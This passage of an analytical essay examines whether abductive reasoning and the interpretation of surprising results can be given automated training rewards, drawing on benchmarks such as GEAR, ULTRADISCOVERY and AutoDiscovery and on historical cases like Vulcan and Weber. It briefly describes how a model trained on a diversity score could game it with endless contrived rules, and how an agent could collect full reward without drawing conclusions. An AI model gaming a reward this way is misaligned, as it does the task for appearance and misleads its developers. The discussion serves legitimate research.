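GEAR avoids this problem but has another. The rule "always 1, except 7 for inputs above 500" also fits the three observations and makes a prediction for every number. Adding it increases the diversity of the set, and so does adding the same rule with 8 in place of 7. A model trained to raise this score could produce an endless supply of grue-like rules. However, when He and colleagues compared pairs of consistent hypotheses, the one with the higher score was usually more likely to predict hidden observations, though the advantage shrank as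 the number of hidden observations grew. Those hypotheses came from models that had not trained on the score, so the result doesn't establish that the score stays reliable when models are trained to raise it.

He and colleagues trained three small models on it, using pairs of better and worse hypotheses. Llama-3.1-8B's share of consistent hypotheses rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, largely because it learned the required format, which it followed 15% of the time before training and 97% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B already followed the format, and its share rose only from 3.7% to 4.1%. Both models' hypotheses became more diverse.

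GEAR doesn't need a judge because its hypotheses are programs, which a computer can run. A computer can't run a hypothesis such as "it rained", so something else has to work out what the rain would have made wet, and whether "there was a shower" is a different hypothesis. He et al. expect a model or another tool to do this, which would bring back the errors that running a program avoids.

### Larger invented worlds

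Some newer benchmarks make the explanation much harder to find but still record the correct one. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes Elenchos, which starts with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for computation, and may alter some of the system's rules. A model has to decide whether any rules changed and, if so, which ones. Models often noticed a change but struggled to identify it. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them.

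*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a world with five work areas and 36 objects. A tutorial teaches the agent that every object is a separate individual working at its own rate. This is true in the tutorial's examples but false elsewhere, because several objects can secretly be one individual acting through each of them in turn. The world stalls at the end of every cycle. The agent gets 200 actions to find out why, and then must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

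A program compares the predicted readings with the true ones and checks the event log to see whether the agent gathered the evidence for each of 18 findings. A finding counts only if the agent's notes also state the right conclusion. Because the notes are in ordinary language, a model judge has to read them. Three experts labelled 51 examples, and the judge's agreement with them was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 on whether the notes stated a conclusion and 0.75 on whether they tied it to actual observations.

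The eleven models that Li and colleagues tested in a common set-up often abandoned the tutorial's theory but never replaced it. When they had to find the explanation unaided, they rejected the theory's main assumption in their notes in 46% of attempts on average, but never proposed the hidden individuals. In a second version, they received a document describing the hidden law in general terms. They then requested about three times as many experiments but gained only about one more finding.

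No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions, although a scripted route could collect the necessary readings in 39. With 600 actions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 predicted all three once, when it had both the document and a set of records that combined the scattered evidence.

Li and colleagues used these scores only for testing. As a training reward, the prediction score would be automatic, grounded and hard to fake, and it would let the agent reach the answer in its own way. But if every attempt scores 0, the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. Counting findings would separate better attempts from worse ones, but it would rely on the judge. Without the judge, an agent could earn the full reward by collecting evidence without drawing a conclusion.

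A judge is also useful if the reward should depend on how the model reached its explanation. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses a judge to classify whether the model reasoned from the evidence to an explanation or guessed one first and then justified it.

### Closed and open hypothesis spaces

The tasks in this section that come with an answer key have a closed hypothesis space, meaning that the task's author has fixed the possible explanations and knows the true one. A hypothesis space is open if nobody has listed the possible explanations or knows which is true. Li and colleagues call their world "epistemically open" because the agent has to invent the terms of the explanation, but it is closed for scoring because they wrote the hidden law.

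In 1975, most doctors would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress or excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained on diagnostic puzzles from 1975, with stress and excess acid in the answer key, would have learned to give the accepted explanation and received less reward for suggesting a bacterial infection.

A high score in a closed space is therefore only weak evidence of ability in an open one. The model may have learned which explanations the author favours, or it may depend on the author to supply the right concepts. The transfer results don't settle this, because the mathematics benchmarks and detective puzzles also have answer keys. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, warns that higher benchmark accuracy doesn't necessarily mean genuine explanatory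 inference.

Low scores are more informative, but they also have limits. A model that can't find a hidden law in a small world, with clean instruments and a guarantee that a law exists, seems unlikely to do better in a laboratory. But scientists already know a lot about their subject when they start, and an invented world makes much of that knowledge useless. Li and colleagues have not yet tested how well people do in theirs.

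### Whether abduction is a separate kind of inference

Some philosophers deny that abduction needs rules of its own, because probability theory already covers it. According to Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

Suppose the lamp is off and the fridge is silent. In these puzzles, a dead bulb causes 80% of lamp failures and a blown fuse causes 20%. A working fridge is silent half the time, and a blown fuse always silences it. The probability of finding the lamp off and the fridge silent is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The probability of a dead bulb is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, and that of a blown fuse is 33%. On this view, the best explanation is the most probable one. Bas van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that anyone who gives good explanations more probability than Bayes' rule does can be led into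 a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

The usual reply is that Bayes' rule ranks hypotheses but doesn't generate them. It could compare the bulb with the fuse only because both were already listed as hypotheses. Salimi and colleagues, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, divide abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. The Bayesian objection is a strong argument against treating selection as a separate kind of inference, but it barely applies to generation, which is what Peirce meant by abduction.

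A Bayesian can argue that no one needs to invent hypotheses if the list already contains every hypothesis that a computer program could express. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a scheme in the 1960s, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Anyone with limited time must still decide which hypotheses to consider, so they still have to generate them, even if we call this a search.

This dispute affects rewards in practice. In a closed puzzle, the program has every probability in the formula, so it can reward a model for expressing a suitable degree of uncertainty. In an open problem, the list of explanations needs an entry for "something else". Suppose we give that entry a 10% chance and reduce the bulb to 72% and the fuse to 18%. To apply Bayes' rule, we then need the probability that the lamp would be off and the fridge silent if "something else" were true. If that probability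 is 0, the chance of "something else" drops to 0%, and if it is 1, the chance rises to about 16%. Nobody can calculate the right probability without first specifying what the "something else" is.

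## What a surprising result leaves open

People usually look for a new explanation because something has surprised them. Peirce's later schema for abduction begins with a surprising fact, and *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) describes surprise as what triggers the search for a hypothesis. A program can measure surprise without knowing the true explanation, which makes it an attractive reward for open problems, but a surprising result may be a discovery, a coincidence or a bug.

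### Two measures of surprise

The simpler measure is surprisal, which depends only on how improbable the result was:

surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A result with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

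Bayesian surprise measures how far a result moves someone's beliefs. The person gives each hypothesis H a probability, sees the result and updates by Bayes' rule. Then

Bayesian surprise = the sum, over all hypotheses, of P(H given result) × log₂ [P(H given result) ÷ P(H)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if the result changes no probabilities. Itti and Baldi proposed using it to measure surprise in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), and used it to predict where people look. When eight people watched video clips, 72% of their eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average.

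White noise on a television shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a screen has 10,000 pixels, each black or white at random. Any particular frame has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its surprisal is 10,000 bits. A viewer who thought there was a 1% chance that the aerial had failed becomes almost certain of it after one frame, which is a Bayesian surprise of log₂(1 ÷ 0.01), or 6.6 bits. The next frame also has a surprisal of 10,000 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is practically 0, because the viewer already knows about the aerial.

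Bayes' rule connects the two measures exactly:

Bayesian surprise = surprisal − the average surprisal the result would still have if we knew which hypothesis was true

The average weights each hypothesis by its probability after the result. The first frame has a surprisal of 10,006.6 bits. For a viewer who already knew that the aerial had failed, that exact pattern would still have had a surprisal of 10,000 bits, so the other 6.6 bits come from learning about the failure. The measures are equal only if every hypothesis that remains possible predicted the result with certainty, because otherwise surprisal also includes noise.

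Itti and Baldi point out that a result can be very improbable under two hypotheses and still not help to choose between them. A coin landing on its edge is rare, but it hardly affects whether we think the coin favours heads.

Neither surprisal nor Bayesian surprise measures importance. Suppose a health survey records a missing weight as 999 kg, and an analyst's program treats that code as a real weight. If 5% of graduates leave the question blank, everyone else answers it, and the true average is 75 kg in both groups, the program will report that graduates weigh 46 kg more on average than other people. This result has a very high surprisal. Its Bayesian surprise is also high, even for a colleague who suspects a bug. If she had put the chance of a bug at 5% before seeing the result and is now nearly certain of one, her Bayesian surprise is 4.3 bits. But the result matters only to the person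 who has to fix the program. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 was very important to physics, though most physicists had expected it.

### Surprise as a reward for search

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses a language model's Bayesian surprise to decide which hypotheses to explore. Like AlphaEvolve, it uses this reward to guide a search and doesn't retrain the model. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave the system datasets from fields such as biology and economics, but no research question. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o propose an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about its outcome, then write and run the Python code and review the results.

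To measure the model's belief, the system asks it 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose it answers "true" 6 times before seeing the results and 27 times afterwards. The system calculates:

belief before = (1 + 6) ÷ (2 + 30) = 0.22

belief after = (1 + 6 + 27) ÷ (2 + 60) = 0.55

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every degree of belief is equally likely. The two numbers are the averages of two Beta distributions, and the Bayesian surprise is the divergence between those distributions. In the original version, the search earned a reward of 1 if the average crossed 0.5, as it did here, and 0 otherwise. Confusingly, the paper calls each crossing a "surprisal". If only 20 of the later answers had been "true", the belief would have doubled to 0.44, but the search would have earned nothing.

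The researchers use a formula to combine the model's answers from before and after it reads the evidence, because the model doesn't combine them sensibly by itself. GPT-4o's belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers implied a belief of 0.51, as if it had no prior knowledge. The formula gives 0.74. A later version lets researchers choose how heavily the new evidence counts, so the amount of surprise depends partly on their choice. That version also measures surprise by the change in average belief instead of the divergence, and gives graded rewards instead of 0 or 1.

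AutoDiscovery explores hypotheses by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each new hypothesis branches off from earlier ones, and the system chooses a branch by the score

surprises in the branch ÷ visits to the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches that the system has rarely tried. If C is 1 and the parent has been visited 25 times, a branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.87 and one with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 1.52, so the system explores the less-visited branch.

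With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. Its lead over a greedy search, which always follows the best branch so far, disappeared when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model.

The original system was also flawed because it measured the model's initial belief without showing the model what the search had already found. A hypothesis that followed from earlier findings could therefore count as a new surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured the belief again after showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The number of surprises fell by about 37%, from 85 to 53 in an average run of 200 hypotheses. Human experts agreed that earlier findings were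 informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Using the updated beliefs in the reward didn't by itself lead the search to more genuine surprises. The researchers also had to filter out hypotheses that earlier findings already gave evidence about and favour ones unlike those tested before. Together, these two changes raised the yield by about 31%.

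### How often people agreed

AutoDiscovery finds results that surprise GPT-4o, which may only reflect a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge. To test whether people would be surprised too, the researchers collected 1,620 hypotheses from searches with four different rewards and had three people rate each one. People found 67% of the hypotheses from the Bayesian-surprise search surprising (95% confidence interval 63–71%). When the reward instead came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, people found 11%, 15% and 21% of the hypotheses surprising, respectively.

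The gap is large, but the 67% figure should be treated with some caution. The researchers recruited the raters, whom the paper calls "domain experts", through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required only a master's degree or doctorate in any of a broad range of technical subjects. The survey questions listed in the paper cover whether the rater believes the hypothesis, whether knowing the answer would be useful and whether the hypothesis is interesting. None of them covers surprise, so the researchers presumably inferred it from the stated beliefs. The overall figure is also higher than the figures for raters with low (64%), medium (66%) and high (62%) familiarity with the subject, which is impossible for an ordinary average of those groups, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

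The direction of the surprises may also have helped. Most of them came when the model had believed a hypothesis that the data then failed to support. GPT-4o tends to write plausible hypotheses, so a rater with no special knowledge might believe them for the same reasons and count as surprised when they fail. A hypothesis can also fail because the dataset is too small to show a real relationship.

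Average ratings were similar for all four rewards, ranging from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to measure reliably. Another explanation may be that searching for surprise doesn't find more important results.

A surprising result may also come from a bug. Two members of the research team checked 175 of the experiments and judged that about 98% followed their plans faithfully, but they worked from written summaries of the plans and results, which may not reveal a subtle bug. Suppose 2% of experiments contain a bug, and those experiments produce a surprise 90% of the time, compared with 20% for sound ones. Then about 8% of the surprises come from bugs. The search returns to surprising branches and builds new hypotheses on their results, so one bug may lead to many more experiments.

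"Surprising means it's worth looking at," says Bodhisattwa Majumder, who works on the system at Ai2, in The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*. He adds that one or two of the surprises might be worth a paper. In breast cancer data, for example, the system found that mutations in the genes PIK3CA and TP53 occurred together less often than chance would predict. The two mutations might serve the same function, cells with both might die, or the pattern might come from the way the hospital selected its patients, and the surprise score would be the same in each case.

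### Duhem's argument

Deciding between such explanations requires an interpretive judgement, a decision about whether a result is an error, a chance event, a reason for a minor correction or a reason to change the theory. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that logic alone can't settle this, because no experiment in physics tests a theory by itself. A prediction also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else affects the result. The reasoning runs as follows:

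1. If the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. Therefore the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

A failed prediction implies only that at least one of the statements used to derive it is false. With one theory and five auxiliary assumptions, 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations of false statements would explain the failure.

Duhem's example was the theory that light consists of particles. As Newton and his followers developed it, the theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that the experiment refuted Newton's whole system of assumptions about light, and that someone could still hold that light consists of particles by changing another part of the system. He thought scientists have to use "good sense" to decide what to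 change, and that they may reasonably disagree for a while.

Scientists can test the auxiliary assumptions separately, for example by calibrating an instrument or having someone else write the program again from scratch. This works well in practice and would quickly expose the 999 kg mistake. Each test relies on further assumptions, but those are often much safer than the one in doubt. Duhem's argument is stronger when the doubtful assumption is that nothing unknown is interfering, because scientists can't list every possible interference and check for it.

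### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice had to make this decision about Newton's theory of gravity. By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted from its predicted path. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a different law so far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier instead questioned the auxiliary assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where an unknown one would have to be. Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter in Berlin on 23 September 1846, searched that night, and found Neptune within 1° of the predicted position.

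Mercury's orbit also didn't match predictions. The point where it comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier showed that this point moved faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds per century, or about 1/84 of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of asteroids inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small dark object cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him and, on 2 January 1860, announced the discovery of a planet, which he called Vulcan.

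Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never confirmed a sighting. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without a new planet, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

Proposing an unseen planet led to a third outcome in the twentieth century. Percival Lowell blamed small remaining discrepancies in the orbits of the outer planets on an undiscovered "Planet X". The search he began led to the discovery of Pluto in 1930, but Pluto turned out to be far too light to cause the discrepancies. They came from an incorrect estimate of Neptune's mass, and they essentially disappeared when astronomers corrected it after the Voyager 2 spacecraft passed Neptune in 1989.

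Le Verrier's proposal that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit was reasonable. Newton's theory had succeeded for more than 170 years, and the same reasoning about Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune only 13 years earlier. Each later search that failed to find Vulcan made a planet massive enough to explain the orbit less likely, but these searches couldn't show what was wrong with Newton's theory. No measure of surprise applied in 1859 could have distinguished Mercury's case from that of Uranus.

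### One result and two correct conclusions

Two people can also disagree about a result without either making a mistake. Suppose an engineer and a biologist see the same striking result from a new analysis. They agree that it had a probability of 0.8 if the effect is real, 0.3 if the program has a bug, and 0.01 by chance if neither is true. But the engineer has often seen such programs fail, while the biologist has good reasons to expect the effect, so they start with different prior probabilities.

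| Explanation | Probability of the result | Engineer, before | Engineer, after | Biologist, before | Biologist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0.8 | 5% | 37% | 20% | 88% |
| Bug | 0.3 | 20% | 56% | 5% | 8% |
| Chance | 0.01 | 75% | 7% | 75% | 4% |

By Bayes' rule, the engineer's probability of a bug is (0.20 × 0.3) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.01), or 56%. The same calculation gives the biologist an 88% probability of a real effect.

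Bayesian surprise is almost the same for the engineer (1.66 bits) and the biologist (1.76 bits). A reward based on it would hardly distinguish them, though one should now look for a bug and the other should plan the next experiment.

Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule doesn't supply the priors. Evidence sometimes can. If 20 of the last 100 programs of this kind had bugs, the engineer's 20% is better than the biologist's 5%. A comparable record is harder to find for an effect nobody has studied before.

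More evidence can also bring their views closer. Suppose another team repeats the study with new data and a new program. The engineer and the biologist agree that the result would appear again with a probability of 0.8 if the effect is real, 0.05 if the first result came from a bug and 0.01 if it was chance. If it does appear, the probability of a real effect rises to 91% for the engineer and 99% for the biologist. If it doesn't, the engineer's probability falls to 11% but the biologist's only to 60%, so they still disagree about which explanation is most likely.

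### The experimenters' regress

This calculation assumes that they agree on how reliable the second study is. The British sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists studying unsettled questions often can't agree on this, because of what he called the experimenters' regress. They need to know the correct result to tell whether an experiment worked, but they need an experiment that worked to know the correct result.

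Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. In 1969, the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. That could mean there were no waves as strong as Weber claimed, or that the new detectors weren't good enough to find them. By the mid-1970s, almost all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins argued that the experiments alone couldn't have forced them to reject it.

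The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin disagreed, citing specific evidence against Weber. A programming error had produced many of the matching signals in one set of Weber's data. Weber had also reported matches with another group's detector, but the two sets of recordings were more than four hours apart because the groups had used different time zones. Critics had calibrated their own detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars, and the detectors had registered the pulses.

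Franklin seems to be right about Weber, whose programming error and time-zone mistake count against him whatever gravitational waves are like. Calibration is less decisive. The experimenters put the pulse into the detector themselves, so they know the right answer, as in a puzzle with a closed hypothesis space. But as Collins pointed out, they still have to assume that a real wave would affect the detector in the same way.

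## Can interpretation be given a reward? The arguments

A program can check a proof in seconds and score a forecast when the event happens. It is less clear what a program could compare an interpretation with, since physicists argued for years about what Weber's signals meant. The case against automated rewards for interpretation has four premises:

1. A training program must be able to compute a reward during training.
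2. Only later evidence or someone's judgement can settle the right interpretation of a surprising result.
3. Later evidence comes too late for training.
4. Judgement is not a checker.

If all four claims are true, no checker can reward the interpretation of surprising results. Models might still learn to interpret results as a by-product of other training, so the argument is more about what developers can reward than about what models can do.

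### How well the premises hold up

Training can tolerate some delay before a reward arrives. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that a million rounds of feedback would take 114 years if each took an hour, and notes that AI's best-known successes, such as Go and protein folding, had feedback in under a second. But few training runs need a million rounds, because a program can check many answers at once. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take 1.2 years with one-hour checks, 28 years with one-day checks and about 870 years with one-month checks. A shorter run could tolerate longer delays.

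The premise about later evidence and judgement is too strong, because existing evidence is often enough to explain a result. For example, an analyst who opens the data file will see that 999 kg is a code for a missing answer. In a generated world, the author already knows the cause. The argument therefore applies only to results that remain puzzling after the obvious checks.

Whether later evidence comes too late depends on the question. Someone can repeat a small machine-learning experiment within an hour, but direct evidence that the Earth moves came 186 years after Copernicus published his theory.

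Judgement can produce a number, but the number depends on who is judging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals and uses only labels that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Even so, the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Judging a proposal differs from interpreting a result, but both require a guess about what further research would show. A model that had learned to imitate such judgements could give rewards automatically, but those rewards wouldn't be grounded.

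### Einstein and the missing error

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that some discoveries give a learning system almost nothing to learn from. When Einstein set out to replace Newton's theory of gravity in 1907, its predictions were nearly perfect. Its only known failure was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. An AI system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, so training would not have led it to rebuild physics around curved space and time.

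The error was small. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, and the unexplained 43 arcseconds are about one part in 12.5 million of the angle it covers. But astronomers had measured the orbit precisely enough to be confident that the excess was real, so a score that compared each error with its measurement uncertainty would have made Mercury stand out.

Einstein had also noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and in December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain it. Zahavy says the anomaly "was not considered important enough", but by his own account Einstein used it twice in 1915, first as evidence against an earlier draft of his theory and then as confirmation of the new equations.

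The table compares what several theories predicted for Mercury's excess, in arcseconds per century.

| Theory | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's, with the known planets | 0 | 43 |
| Newton's with a changed exponent (Hall, 1894) | 43 | 0 |
| Nordström's, 1913 | −7 | 50 |
| Einstein's draft, 1913 | 18 | 25 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 0 |

A reward based on these errors would have ranked general relativity above the 1913 draft, and the draft above Newton's theory. But it could only have compared theories that someone had already proposed.

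It would also have given the American astronomer Asaph Hall the same reward as Einstein. Hall changed the exponent of the distance in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, a value he chose to fit Mercury's orbit. For nine years this was the easiest way to remove the error, until Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's orbit ruled it out in 1903. Zahavy expects that AI would likewise patch Newton's theory instead of trying a new geometry that makes the theory more complicated before it becomes simpler.

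Physics also contained a contradiction between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, in which no influence travels faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI system might find such a contradiction by itself, and a program could reward it for doing so. Einstein's general relativity removed the contradiction, but so did a theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, in which gravity doesn't bend light. Astronomers didn't observe starlight bending until an eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein completed general relativity.

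A weaker form of Zahavy's argument about missing signals therefore seems right. The evidence available in 1907 gave some reason to look for a new theory of gravity but very little guidance about which one.

His paper also claims, separately, that language models can't invent such theories because they have no physical experience. Einstein imagined how a person falling from a roof would feel, and concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds to act in, so that they can run thought experiments like this.

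This claim could be false even if the other is true. A robot with long experience of falling would still have received almost no reward in 1907 for proposing curved space, and if a good reward existed, a model without a body might learn from it. The evidence for the claim about bodies is also weaker, since it rests mostly on Einstein's own descriptions of how he thought. Those descriptions show how one physicist reached the idea, but not that it was the only way to reach it.

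### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Nicolaus Copernicus's theory of 1543 posed a different problem for an automated reward, because it was better than Ptolemy's theory but didn't reduce the considerable error in its predictions. Ptolemy, writing in the second century, had put the Earth at the centre of the universe and made each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one. Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and made the Earth a planet.

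A reward for accuracy would have given Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems nearly the same score. The historian Owen Gingerich found that the two were about equally accurate. For Mars, the errors of both reached about 5 degrees, or ten times the apparent width of the Moon. Gingerich also recalculated the tables in use before Copernicus and found that they relied on Ptolemy's original design with almost no additions, contrary to the claim sometimes made that centuries of added epicycles had made Ptolemy's system more accurate.

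A reward for simplicity might have favoured either Ptolemy's system or Copernicus's, depending on what it counted. Ptolemy used the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's epicycle seems to move at a steady speed. Copernicus disliked it because he thought heavenly motions should be combinations of uniform circular ones. To remove it, he had to add small epicycles of his own, so his system didn't clearly have fewer circles than Ptolemy's.

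Copernicus did have one good argument at the time. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards. In his system, this has to happen whenever the Earth overtakes an outer planet or an inner planet overtakes the Earth. In Ptolemy's system, each of the five planets has one motion synchronized with the Sun's, for no apparent reason. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that statistical measures like AIC can reward this kind of unification, since one fact about the Earth replaces five separate coincidences. A program could therefore have favored Copernicus's system on these grounds in 1543, if its designer had known to look for them.

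But in 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a system in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. It explains the backward motion equally well. It also implies the same phases of Venus, which Galileo observed in 1610 and which refuted Ptolemy's system. Evidence that favoured Copernicus over both rivals took much longer:

| Year | Evidence | Years after 1543 |
|---|---|---|
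| 1627 | Johannes Kepler's tables, which used elliptical orbits around the Sun, were far more accurate than earlier ones | 84 |
| 1729 | James Bradley reported small yearly shifts in the stars' positions, caused by the Earth's speed | 186 |
| 1838 | Friedrich Bessel measured a nearby star's shift as the Earth moves from one side of the Sun to the other | 295 |

Most astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory before Bessel's work, or even Bradley's, because it had led to other successful theories. Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, explained Kepler's ellipses and the fall of objects on Earth with one law, and by then few astronomers still put the Earth at the centre. A reward given in 1543 would have had to measure how useful Copernicus's theory would be to Kepler and Newton.

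The same difficulty arises with special relativity. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that the theories of Einstein and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz were at first about equally good at explaining the known data. Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein's theory was far more productive in the end, and led to E = mc².

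### How people evaluate different kinds of research

Scientific revolutions are an extreme case. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate its output. The paper is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the division applies more widely.

- **Number-go-up** research succeeds if it improves a clear measure, such as a model's accuracy.
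- **Normal science** raises questions such as whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith includes mathematics.
- **Conceptual research**, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, has no experiments or formal methods to rely on, so people can evaluate it only by thinking about it.

Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating the first two, because people have a good record of doing so. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people have reached much less agreement.

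His optimism about normal science doesn't contradict the four-premise argument, because he is asking whether people can evaluate the research, with AI's help if necessary. A program can answer some of his questions about normal science, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but judging whether a result is interesting requires interpretation. Number-go-up research also requires interpretation, since someone has to decide whether a small improvement is real and what to try next. The division therefore shows where a final score exists better than it separates interpretation from other work.

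He also suggests that developers could get around the argument by training AI systems on tasks that people can evaluate well, then studying how the systems behave on tasks that are harder to evaluate. This requires no reward for the harder tasks, but developers would still need good evidence that the skill carries over.

### Training on past science

Backtesting avoids the wait for later evidence by using evidence that has already arrived. A program could give a model only what scientists knew at some earlier date, ask for an interpretation, and score the answer against what they found out afterwards. For example, it could ask how likely it was, given what was known in 1859, that an unseen planet caused Mercury's excess motion, and apply the Brier score to the answer. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model in much the same way, using news events instead of scientific results.

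If a language model was trained on text about Einstein, its training data already contains the answer. Developers could train a new model only on text from before 1859, but they would have far less text. They could also use results published after the model's training data ends, but these stop being useful once a newer model has been trained on them.

The choice of questions can give away answers too. Nobody would write a question about Mercury's orbit in 1859 if the excess in its precession had turned out to be a copying error, so a model could learn that any anomaly in a question is important. To prevent this, the designer would have to include many anomalies that turned out to be unimportant, which scientists are less likely to have written up.

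The score also depends on when the designer stops collecting evidence. In 1815, the English chemist William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and by 1860 better measurements had convinced many chemists that Prout was wrong. By 1920, Francis Aston had shown that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, about three-quarters with a mass of 35 and one-quarter with a mass of 37, which gives an average of 35.5. A program would have penalised belief in Prout's idea if it used the evidence of 1860, but mostly rewarded it if it used the evidence of 1920.

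Some backtests measure a result's influence rather than its truth. *TastyBench* asks models to predict which of two papers will gain citations faster. Current models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. A paper can gain citations because it is useful, its topic is fashionable or many people are correcting it.

Backtesting seems most promising for ordinary results, such as whether a reported effect survived a later study, because there are thousands of them. Scientific revolutions are too rare, with only a few dozen cases to train on. A model that in 1859 gave the planet Vulcan a 90% chance of existing would have had good reasons, but would have received a reward of −0.81 because Vulcan doesn't exist. Training on so few cases couldn't distinguish poor judgement from bad luck.

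### Replication and new experiments

A program could instead wait for a new experiment and compare its result with the model's interpretation. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026), a review article not yet peer-reviewed, describes how this might work in biology. It contrasts biology with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort. In biology each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so an AI system would have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

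Noise may be the smallest of these problems. Suppose an independent repeat confirms 80% of real effects and 5% of false ones. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.75. Since J is above 0, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that a model would still learn to tell real effects from false ones. Errors of this kind are also fairly random, so they should mostly slow learning.

Cost is a bigger problem, though repeating a study once is enough to score every interpretation a model gives of its result. If the model gave 16 per result, scoring as many answers as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used (5.3 million) would take about 330,000 experiments. At $1,000 each, they would cost $330 million. For each of Hu and colleagues' 7B specialists, 400 puzzles were enough. If 400 results were also enough for interpretation, the experiments would cost $400,000, but nobody knows how many results a model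 would need.

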